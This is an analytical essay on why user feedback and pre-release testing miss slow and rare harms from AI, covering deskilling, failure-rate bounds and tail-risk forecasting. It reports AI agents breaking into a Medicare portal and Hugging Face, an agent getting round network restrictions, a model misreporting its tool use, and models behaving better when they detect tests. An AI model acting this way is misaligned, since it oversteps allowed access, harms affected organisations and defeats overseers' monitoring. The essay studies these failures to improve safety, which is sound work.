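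A study can follow people for weeks without measuring the cumulative effects of using AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) gave 2,302 British people one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75% said they had followed the advice. So did 60% of a comparison group who had talked about hobbies, which suggests that people report following advice rather easily. The researchers found no lasting difference in well-being between the two groups. The study is useful evidence about the delayed effect of one conversation, but it hardly bears on the effects of repeated use.

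### Whether effects this small matter

A sceptic can argue that these trials found little. The differences are a few points on self-reported scales, and measures closer to behaviour often didn't change. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person, or with nobody. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, yet their donations did not differ. If people can rate an adviser more highly without acting differently, it is reasonable to doubt that a slight change in a questionnaire score will alter many lives.

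A small average effect can still matter for people who are close to needing help. Suppose that loneliness follows a bell curve and that a person needs help once they are two standard deviations above the current average, as about 2.3% of people are. If everyone's loneliness rises by 0.13 standard deviations, the share becomes 3.1%, or roughly 8,000 more people in every million users, and hardly any of the others would notice a difference.

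The average also doesn't show who changed. A mean change of 0.13 standard deviations could come from everyone changing slightly, or from one person in ten changing by 1.3 standard deviations and the rest not changing. The evidence on whether the effects are concentrated in some people is mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that they were concentrated in people with weak social ties or high trust in AI. But in the British trial, for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a cooler one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

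The sceptic has a stronger case on behaviour, since there is so far little evidence that chatbots slowly change it. But it is too early to conclude that they don't, because the longest of these trials lasted four weeks and many people have used chatbots for years.

### When a skill fades

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) provides a rare measurement of how well people work without AI after getting used to it. It covers four Polish centres that introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel, and includes only examinations done without the software. In these examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

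A drop of that size in some 1,400 examinations is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But every centre used the software, leaving none for comparison, so a change in patients or workload over the same months could account for part of the drop. Three months also seems quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when they knew the software was off, which would be easier to reverse.

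User feedback would be unlikely to reveal this decline in doctors' skill, because it shows only when the tool is missing, and doctors judge the tool when they have it. A doctor who misses an adenoma gets no signal of the mistake, and the patient goes home relieved. Similarly, students who had used AI freely scored lower without it, a problem that only a test without the AI could have exposed.

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars as disempowered, since that person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. This seems right for most skills that machines have taken over, and a study that counted every lost skill as damage would overstate the problem. The doctors' case is different because they still had to work without the software on some days. The woman with the landlord is somewhere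 in between, since she may never need to write a formal complaint herself again but will probably have to tell someone something awkward in person.

Some skills also help people to check the tool. A lawyer who has stopped reading cases will check citations less often and take longer to see that one doesn't support the argument. As users lose these skills, they notice fewer failures, and the developer receives fewer complaints. In the invented example of a visible fault, users noticed 30% of 10,000 failures, and the developer could expect 48 reports. If the share noticed falls to 20% because people have lost practice, the developer can expect only 32. The system fails as often as before, but complaints have dropped by a third, so the team will probably conclude that its last update worked.

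### What a developer can find when it looks

OpenAI has shown that a developer can study some slow effects without waiting for complaints. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to search more than three million conversations for signs of loneliness or dependence, for users seeking support, and for smaller cues such as the chatbot calling someone "honey". No person read the conversations. The researchers also surveyed about 4,000 users and followed some 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months.

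Most of these heavy users seldom showed the signs, but a few showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over the three months, the signs held steady or became rarer in most users but became more common in a small group. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives had caused the increase. A developer that looked only at averages would have missed this group, and its members had no obvious reason to report themselves.

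In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. The estimate shows that OpenAI can measure this attachment when it chooses to, but the figure depends on where the company drew the line between attachment and ordinary fondness. It also doesn't show how many of these people would have been just as isolated without a chatbot.

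A developer could test whether a feature such as memory affects loneliness and friendships by withholding it from a randomly chosen group for six months and surveying everyone at the start and end. This would measure the effect of the feature, but not of chatbots as a whole. Phang and colleagues argue that people should know about and agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being. That seems right, and it means the subjects would be volunteers. Volunteers may differ from other users, but a comparison between randomly assigned volunteers is still much better evidence of causes than a correlation with heavy use.

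As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues propose an optional mode that developers would train and judge on delayed outcomes, such as regret and progress towards the user's own goals. The user could ask it to act as a coach, and could overrule it. This avoids paternalism but depends on people choosing the mode. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

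### The same argument about whole societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to economies, governments and culture. These systems have served human interests partly because they needed people. Firms need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have had to keep people reasonably content. If AI systems become better and cheaper at this work, each firm or ministry gains by replacing some of its people. In Sharma and colleagues' summary of the argument, people who become less central to societal systems also become less able to keep them in line with human values. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, and each replacement may be a sensible decision that pleases the customer who made it.

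Sharma and colleagues add that people could find themselves competing with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. For example, a speechwriter with an AI assistant might write five speeches in the time a colleague needs for one, but the speeches might drift away from what the writer believes. If employers reward the higher output, more and more public speech will express values that nobody fully holds, even though people still sign it.

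This argument is about the future, and the trials above do little to test it. Much depends on whether people can keep their influence once nobody needs their labour. Retired people vote and defend their pensions very effectively without doing paid work, which counts against the idea that influence depends on work. But they live in states that still depend on taxing workers. Some governments that rely on oil revenue have been much less attentive to their citizens, though Norway's has not.

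Unlike a private habit, a society-wide change would leave traces in published statistics, such as employment figures and the share of income that goes to wages, and voters can react to them. But there is no second economy without AI to compare with, so people could argue for years about the cause while the change continued.

### Leaded petrol and other old alarms

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay by John Wentworth, gives leaded petrol as a historical example. Lead made engines run more smoothly, so drivers got what they had paid for. The harm took so long to appear that a proper test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and public use of leaded petrol was in effect that test. The essay considers the objection that anything able to wipe out humanity would be more conspicuous than lead. It answers that a slow harm may come first and make the conspicuous one possible,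 for instance by making people less intelligent or more aggressive, as lead did.

Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when companies began adding it to petrol. Workers who made the additive died in 1924, and some experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The US Surgeon General then appointed a committee, which examined about 250 men over several months. It found no good grounds for a ban but advised further study because longer exposure might prove harmful. Sales continued, and governments did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s. The committee was right to be cautious, but people treated its short study, which had found little harm, as a reason to carry on for half a century. Someone could easily misuse the null results from four-week chatbot trials in the same way.

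Lead may also be an unrepresentative example. It is famous because the alarm was justified, while additives that turned out to be harmless get little attention. Plato has Socrates worry that writing will weaken people's memories. Later generations worried about novels, television and pocket calculators, and most people today would not give any of these up. Anyone who predicted disaster each time would have a poor record, so widespread worry about chatbots is weak evidence that they do slow harm.

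But that record doesn't show that those technologies were all harmless. Few of them went through a long trial with a comparison group, and the people who now judge that television did no harm grew up with it. Writing may well have weakened memory, as Socrates feared, and still have been worth it. The same could turn out to be true of chatbots. Finding out would have a modest cost. Fang and colleagues paid $100 to each person who completed their 28-day trial. At that rate, paying participants in a six-month trial with two groups of 930 people would cost about $1.2 million.

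## Rare actions with large consequences

A six-month trial can reveal a harm that grows a little every day, but it would probably miss a rare high-stakes action. For example, an AI agent might erase a hospital's appointments while tidying up the hospital's files, but only once in 50 million attempts.

The failure may be obvious, and the hospital's staff might report the empty calendar within the hour, but by then the appointments would be gone. A developer that corrects a chatbot's invented citations still protects most of the people who will ever use it, because each invented citation causes only a small part of the total harm. In the hospital, the first failure may cause most of the harm.

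This problem arises only when an action is both rare and seriously harmful. A week of testing would reveal that agents erased one calendar in a hundred, and the developer could wait for complaints if they erased only lists of lunch orders.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent has performed n actions without a disaster. Let p be the chance that any one action causes a disaster, and assume that the actions are independent. The chance of getting through all n safely is (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could be before such a run becomes implausibly lucky, set that chance at 5%:

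(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be zero.

One million actions without a disaster are therefore still consistent with a disaster rate of 3 in a million. If the developer then releases the agent and it performs 100 million actions a week, that rate would mean 300 disasters a week. The million test actions would equal less than two hours of use at that scale.

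The rule also assumes that people would notice every failure. If they notice only one in ten, the chance of a *noticed* failure is p/10, and the bound becomes ten times weaker, at 30/n. It then allows up to 3,000 failures a week in the same million actions. This hardly matters for an erased calendar, which the owner would notice, but it matters a great deal if the agent copies confidential files, because the originals stay in place and the owner sees nothing wrong.

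Wider use provides more evidence about the failure rate but also more chances to fail. After a week of 100 million actions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100 million, which allows up to three expected failures in the next equally busy week. After a week of a thousand actions without a failure, the bound is 3 in a thousand, which allows the same number. However many users a developer has, it needs three years without a disaster at the current level of use to be 95% confident that the expected number is below one a year.

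The estimate also assumes that actions are independent, which can make the risk look smaller than it is. If 1,000 customers each run the same nightly job 1,000 times, the developer has a million actions without a failure but has seen only 1,000 different situations. A failure that depends on something unusual in a customer's files would show up on the first night or not at all. For that kind of failure, n is closer to 1,000, and up to three in every thousand new customers could be at risk.

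### Why the bound lapses

A failure rate applies only to the model, tasks and permissions it was measured with. Suppose the agent had permission to delete things in only 10,000 of the million clean actions. It couldn't have erased a calendar in the other 990,000, so they don't show how it behaves when it can. The bound on the failure rate with that permission is therefore 3 in 10,000. If the developer now grants the permission for every action, 100 million actions a week could include up to 30,000 failures.

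A new model raises the same difficulty, because the old model's record is relevant only to the extent that the new one behaves similarly, and the record can't show whether it does. A company that replaces its model every few months will never have a clean three-year record for any of them.

Rates of misbehaviour also change while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. For the typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's release than between that model and the next. OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions and other settings at the time, so users' changing habits may explain only part of the variation. A bound calculated from one month's traffic may therefore not hold two months later.

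### How a few events can dominate the total loss

Suppose an agent makes a million small mistakes a year that cost $1 each to fix. It also has a 1% chance each year of making a mistake that costs $1 billion. The average loss is $11 million a year, and $10 million of that comes from the $1 billion mistake, which has a 90% chance of not happening in a given decade.

After ten years without the disaster, the developer's records would show losses of $1 million a year. If the developer spent its whole safety budget on the small mistakes and halved them, it could report a 50% improvement, even though the true average loss would have fallen by less than 5%.

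Large losses add more to the total than small ones only if frequency falls more slowly than size rises. If losses ten times as large are only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in size doubles the amount added to the total. If they are twenty times as rare, small losses matter more. AI agents have not been in wide use long enough to show which pattern their failures follow. If large losses do add more, an average taken from a short record will usually be too low.

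### Forecasting a failure before it happens

When a test finds no failures, a developer can learn more by measuring how likely each query was to produce one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to do this. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The researchers call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.

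The forecast rests on the riskiest queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p)

and rank the queries by it. A branch of statistics called extreme value theory suggests that, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to see how risky the worst query is likely to be in a much larger sample.

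An invented case shows what the line implies. Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. Written as powers of ten, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. The method assumes that it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Source |
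|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A tester who asked each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers tried the method on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a model to write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from small samples of them, and checked the forecasts against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

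Across all the sample sizes in the main test of worst-query risk, 72% of forecasts came that close, yet the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must typically have been off by a factor of more than 3,000. These misses matter less than their size suggests, because the test measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is often minute. A forecast of one in a trillion when the truth is one in a billion makes little practical difference. Underestimates are the dangerous errors for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the method underestimated the risk in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest.

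When Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers, which is closer to real use, the typical error was only a factor of about 1.5, though this test was smaller. They also forecast how often different standing instructions would lead a model to choose answers that sought power or resisted shutdown. Their estimates of how common such instructions were turned out to be off by a factor of about 11 on average. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model that chooses such an answer may not act the same way when it has real tools.

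The total risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

The forecasts assume that the test queries and the real ones contain the same mix of requests. The experiments were designed so that they did. In deployment, the mix changes as attackers switch approaches when one fails and customers find new uses for a more capable model. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that a forecast based on ten data points is sensitive to which queries are sampled. Their largest forecasts covered hundreds of thousands of queries, whereas developers receive billions.

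### Testing before release in 2026

Williams and Micah Carroll had earlier shown that a model can learn to exploit gullible simulated users. They were later among the OpenAI researchers who tried to predict how a new model would behave in real use. The team took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for misbehaviour. After the release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the predictions had been. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

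When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour where the two methods could be compared, the simulation's predictions were correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions based on a standard set of difficult prompts. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

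For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation did no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. Its worst error was on what the team calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers blame differences between the simulated and real environments, most of which they think they can fix.

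This approach suits fairly common failures better than disasters. Williams and colleagues aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, which is also the bound that the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no failures. At 100 million conversations a week, a failure just below that threshold could happen nearly 3,000 times a week. The researchers say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million, and the formula above gives about a 90% chance of missing it. They suggest sampling dangerous situations more heavily and then correcting for the excess, but they note that this would still miss failures that arise only when a model gains new abilities or tools.

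Agents are harder to test because their actions change the world outside the conversation. A realistic test might require live systems, where an unreleased agent could do the damage the test was meant to predict. The OpenAI team instead had a second model imitate the tools. When that model had enough information about the original session, another model could hardly tell its imitations from the real tools. This is encouraging, but a convincing imitation of a hospital's computer may still lack the particular flaw that leads to harm.

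The simulation is also harder than ordinary tests for a model to distinguish from real use. When the researchers asked a model to tell the two apart, it recognised at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of conventional tests, but labelled only about 5% of real conversations as tests. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones. If a model behaves better when it can tell that it is being tested, a million clean test actions may be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use.

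Other researchers deliberately look for rare failures and then estimate how rare they are. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability that a model will consume extreme amounts of computing resources, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their method moves in stages towards increasingly severe behaviour. For example, if one prompt in ten passes the first stage, one in ten of those passes the next, and so on through six stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in a million, which can be estimated without running millions of prompts. But the probability applies to the prompts that the method generates. A hospital's requests may have a quite different mix, so the figure is more useful for comparing two models than for predicting the number of severe failures.

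*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often repeated answers to a single query would be harmful. Many more queries can produce harmful answers than one answer to each would suggest. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches a model's internal activity for signs of rare events, which requires access that outsiders usually lack. These methods make it much easier to measure a failure that someone has already thought of. They help less with failures nobody has described, because the tester has to specify what counts as severe before the search begins.

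### How long two breaches took to discover

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long a serious action by an AI agent can go undiscovered. Both involved OpenAI's agents doing internal work, so, as with the agents that flooded DseWiki, no customer could complain.

On 18 June, an agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. The company says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. In July, agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation of cybersecurity skills.

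| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 18 June | Mainly 11–13 July |
| Who discovered it | OpenAI, in a later review of its records | Hugging Face disclosed a breach, and OpenAI then traced it to its own agents |
| When OpenAI knew | By 11 August | 20 July |
| When the affected organisation knew | After OpenAI's email of 10 September | By 16 July |
| OpenAI's detection lag | About 54 days | About a week |

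Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It took another 30 days to notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email to the agency went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived.

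The agency had not detected the intrusion on its own. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wants the investigation to examine why government systems did not detect it. The failure was therefore less obvious than an erased calendar. Nothing seemed wrong for nearly eight weeks, although the failure was clearly serious once someone knew about it.

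Late discovery makes any count of failure-free actions unreliable. If someone at OpenAI had applied the rule of three on 1 July, they would have counted the Medicare run as a success. A developer that takes eight weeks to discover a failure can't assume the last eight weeks were free of failures, and for a new model those weeks may be most of the data it has.

Hugging Face knew about the breach of its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents had caused it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruder had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

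OpenAI had received earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw agents in testing reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The company later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. That is easier to see in hindsight, and the published accounts don't show how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. People had noticed, traced and reported the problem before anyone outside was hurt, but those who had to assess the report did not give it enough weight.

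### When wide use helps

If a system takes 100 million actions a week, a failure that occurs once in 10 million actions will occur ten times a week. No laboratory could produce as many cases, and a developer with good records could compare them, find the common cause and check that the fix worked. For failures that do moderate harm, this is a strong argument for releasing a system widely. Drug regulators use similar reasoning when they watch for side effects too rare to show up in a trial.

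The argument that wide use makes rare failures easier to study gets weaker as the stakes rise, because wide use helps only by letting more of them happen. Ten failures a week are a useful sample if each one wastes a customer's afternoon, but nobody would accept ten a week for the sake of learning from them if each one closed a hospital.

A better version of the argument relies on near misses, events that could have ended in disaster but didn't. The most persuasive example comes from aviation. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly cleared a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the high ground, and all 92 people on board died.

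In 1976 the United States started a confidential scheme for reporting aviation incidents. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could suspend them. The regulator waives some penalties for those who report promptly, so people have a reason to report even incidents that did no damage.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that AI developers should learn from aviation and other dangerous industries. It notes that public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and usually lack the information, such as an agent's written reasoning, needed to explain why the agent acted as it did. It recommends that developers keep records of agents' activity and give investigators access to them.

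Those records matter even more for agents than for aircraft. A pilot who has just missed a ridge knows it, but an agent's near miss may be recorded only in a few lines among billions of runs, where nobody will see it without searching. The Medicare intrusion happened more than three weeks before the worst of the Hugging Face attack and might have served as a warning, but OpenAI only found it four weeks afterwards.

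### Whether small accidents predict large ones

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers took this to mean that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion. If the same were true of AI, a developer could reduce the risk of disaster just by addressing users' everyday complaints.

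Critics such as the safety engineer Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original records are lost. The more important objection is that minor and major accidents often have different causes. Falls on stairs are much more common than refinery explosions, and better handrails don't prevent explosions. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rate for a sign that the refinery's dangerous processes were under control.

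So a fall in complaints about wrong dates is no evidence that an agent has become less likely to break into a government website. Useful warnings come from events that share a cause with the disaster and differ mainly in how they ended. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June were of this kind because they concerned agents that were already crossing limits in testing, and Heinrich's critics would not object to taking them seriously.

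Even the right kind of near miss is easy to misread as evidence of safety. If an agent has got past its restrictions 50 times and no harm has followed, the rule of three still leaves up to a 6% chance that the next escape will be harmful. At ten escapes a week, that could mean a harmful one roughly every two weeks.

A developer can learn more from each near miss by investigating how it might have ended. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has called for independent investigators to examine whether an agent would have done something worse in different circumstances, and whether the developer's planned corrections would deal with the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Researchers could test the first question by rerunning the agent in a simulated environment, without waiting for another escape. METR acknowledges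 that a full investigation could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have moved on to another model.

An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. So far that looks too pessimistic, because a milder warning followed within weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got round its network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this after about 15 minutes and that a person began to look into it three minutes later. That is much faster than 54 days. But the company then found similar cases whose severity its monitoring had underrated, and the agent it did catch kept running for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it.

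## Estimating what reports leave out

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching its own records, but it can't know how many similar cases the search missed, and reviewing the known cases again would not help. To estimate what a channel misses, someone has to look for the same kind of failure in a different way and check how many of those cases the channel had caught. Researchers have done this longest with the side effects of medicines.

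### What doctors leave unreported

Many countries run schemes through which doctors, and often patients, can report suspected side effects of drugs. As with a thumbs-down, a report arrives only if someone notices a problem, blames the product and bothers to report it. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate how much these schemes miss. The studies had searched intensively for side effects in a group of patients, then checked whether the same cases appeared in the reporting scheme. In the median study, the scheme had missed 94% of them.

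A regulator can't safely multiply its reports by about 17 to estimate the total number of reactions, because the middle half of the estimates of the share that goes unreported ran from 82% to 98%. A hundred reports could represent about 560 reactions at one end of that range and 5,000 at the other.

Doctors do not reliably report serious drug reactions more often than other reactions. In five studies of general practice, a median of 80% of serious reactions and 95% of all reactions went unreported, but in five hospital studies the median for serious reactions was 95%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes away in sheets. The condition is hard to miss, yet only 4% of the episodes reached the national reporting scheme. At one Australian centre, however, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe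 skin reactions had a report on file, so local reporting habits evidently matter a great deal.

The figures used for comparison have faults too. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared British reports with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction. Reports ranged from 0% to 130% of admissions. Where the figure exceeded 100%, there were more reports than recorded admissions, so the hospital records were incomplete or labelled the cases differently.

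Even an intensive search counts only the reactions that somebody recognises as side effects. If a 70-year-old on a new painkiller has a heart attack and everyone blames her age, the case is missing from both the reports and the total. The 94% therefore mostly measures losses at the reporting step of the feedback chain. More cases are lost at the earlier steps, when people fail to notice a harm or trace it to its cause.

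### Thalidomide and rofecoxib

Thalidomide went on sale in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It injured more than 10,000 children. Its best-known effect is phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arm are short or missing and the hand grows close to the shoulder. The condition had been so rare that doctors began looking for a cause at once, according to *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)*, a biographical article about a doctor who investigated the drug. They considered genes, pollution and nuclear tests. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified thalidomide as the cause.

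*Safety surveillance for PrEP in pregnant and breastfeeding women* lists thalidomide among the harms that doctors discovered through individual case reports. Thalidomide was about as favourable a case as this method could have, but the discovery still took around four years. The children it harmed had not taken the drug, and their mothers may have been satisfied with how well it worked.

Vargesson (2015) points out in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* that the true number of thalidomide victims will probably never be known. The drug could damage almost any organ, many affected babies probably died before birth, and nobody knows how often it harmed internal organs. If a child had a malformed kidney but normal arms, few people would have suspected that a sleeping pill was the cause.

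Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx from 1999, made heart attacks more common among people with arthritis. Many of them were old enough to be at risk anyway, so the harm looked like ordinary bad luck. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (2005) used the records of a Californian health provider to compare rofecoxib with celecoxib, a rival drug. Among all patients on drugs of this type, about 3.5 in every 1,000 had a heart attack or sudden cardiac death each year. The odds were about 1.6 times as high with rofecoxib as with celecoxib, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 2.3.

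At that rate, rofecoxib would cause about two extra cases a year among 1,000 patients. A doctor with 50 patients on the drug would see about one extra case in ten years and couldn't tell which case the drug had caused. David Graham of the Food and Drug Administration, who led the study, estimated 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease across the United States.

The evidence against rofecoxib came from several directions:

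| Source | When it pointed to heart attacks |
|---|---|
| VIGOR, a trial against another painkiller, naproxen | June 2000 |
| European health records, analysed years later | Third quarter of 2000 |
| British general practice records, analysed years later | Within two years of the launch |
| APPROVe, a trial against placebo | September 2004, the month of the withdrawal |
| Spontaneous reports sent to the World Health Organization | Fourth quarter of 2004 |

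The earliest warning came from the VIGOR trial, in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. People initially misread the difference as evidence that naproxen protected the heart, an explanation that the Californian study later contradicted.

The spontaneous reports arrived late, and their dates were misleading. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found 2,422 reports of heart attacks in the WHO's database with rofecoxib as the suspected cause. The first arrived at the end of 2003, over four years after the drug's approval. About 93% of the heart attacks had happened before the drug was withdrawn, but people reported them only after the publicity. Large waves of reports arrived in 2006 and 2008, when nobody was taking the drug any more, so an analyst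 who went by arrival dates would have thought the danger was growing.

The researchers in the two analyses of health records already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Someone watching hundreds of drugs at the time would have had many false alarms to sort out. Patadia and colleagues also admit that their method did not correct for other differences between people who took rofecoxib and people who didn't, and that getting the data could have taken six months to a year. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib*, tried two methods on the British records. They found the danger only after two years when they compared patients with their own earlier months, and only after three when they compared them with other patients.

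Case reports suit rare events that have few causes other than the drug, while databases suit events that are common even without it, according to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*. AI failures divide similarly. An invented court case is like phocomelia, the rare limb defect linked to thalidomide, because a judge who finds one will suspect a chatbot at once. Loneliness, poor exam results and quarrels between sisters were common long before chatbots, so a single case is not enough to implicate a chatbot.

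### Counting what two searches both missed

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch and tag some, release them, and later catch more. If a tenth of the second catch carries tags, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* describes how the method spread from ecology to the study of disease, where two lists of patients replace the two catches. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many bugs two reviewers both missed.

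Suppose user reports reveal 40 failures of an AI system, an audit finds 60, and 6 appear in both. Users had then reported 6 of the audit's 60, or 10%. If they report 10% of all failures, their 40 reports imply

40 × 60 / 6 = 400

failures in total. Together the two searches found 40 + 60 − 6 = 94 different failures, so both missed about 306.

Six matches are too few for a precise estimate. Three would have given an estimate of 800, and twelve would have given 200. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses the statistician Douglas Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for a tendency to overestimate when matches are few. In this example it gives (41 × 61 / 7) − 1, or about 356.

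The more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes the two searches are independent: the audit must be no more likely to find a failure that users have reported than one they haven't. In practice, a conspicuous failure is easy for both to find. Suppose there are really 1,000 failures, of which 200 are conspicuous and 800 are well hidden:

| Kind of failure | True number | Reported by users | Found by the audit | Expected in both |
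|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 200 | 32 (16%) | 36 (18%) | 5.76 |
| Hidden | 800 | 8 (1%) | 24 (3%) | 0.24 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 6 |

The developer gets the same figures as before and estimates 400 failures, but there are actually 1,000. If there were another 10,000 that neither users nor auditors could find, the estimate would still be 400.

The estimate is too high if the auditors avoid whatever users have already complained about, because the lists then hardly overlap. With a single match, the estimate would have been 2,400.

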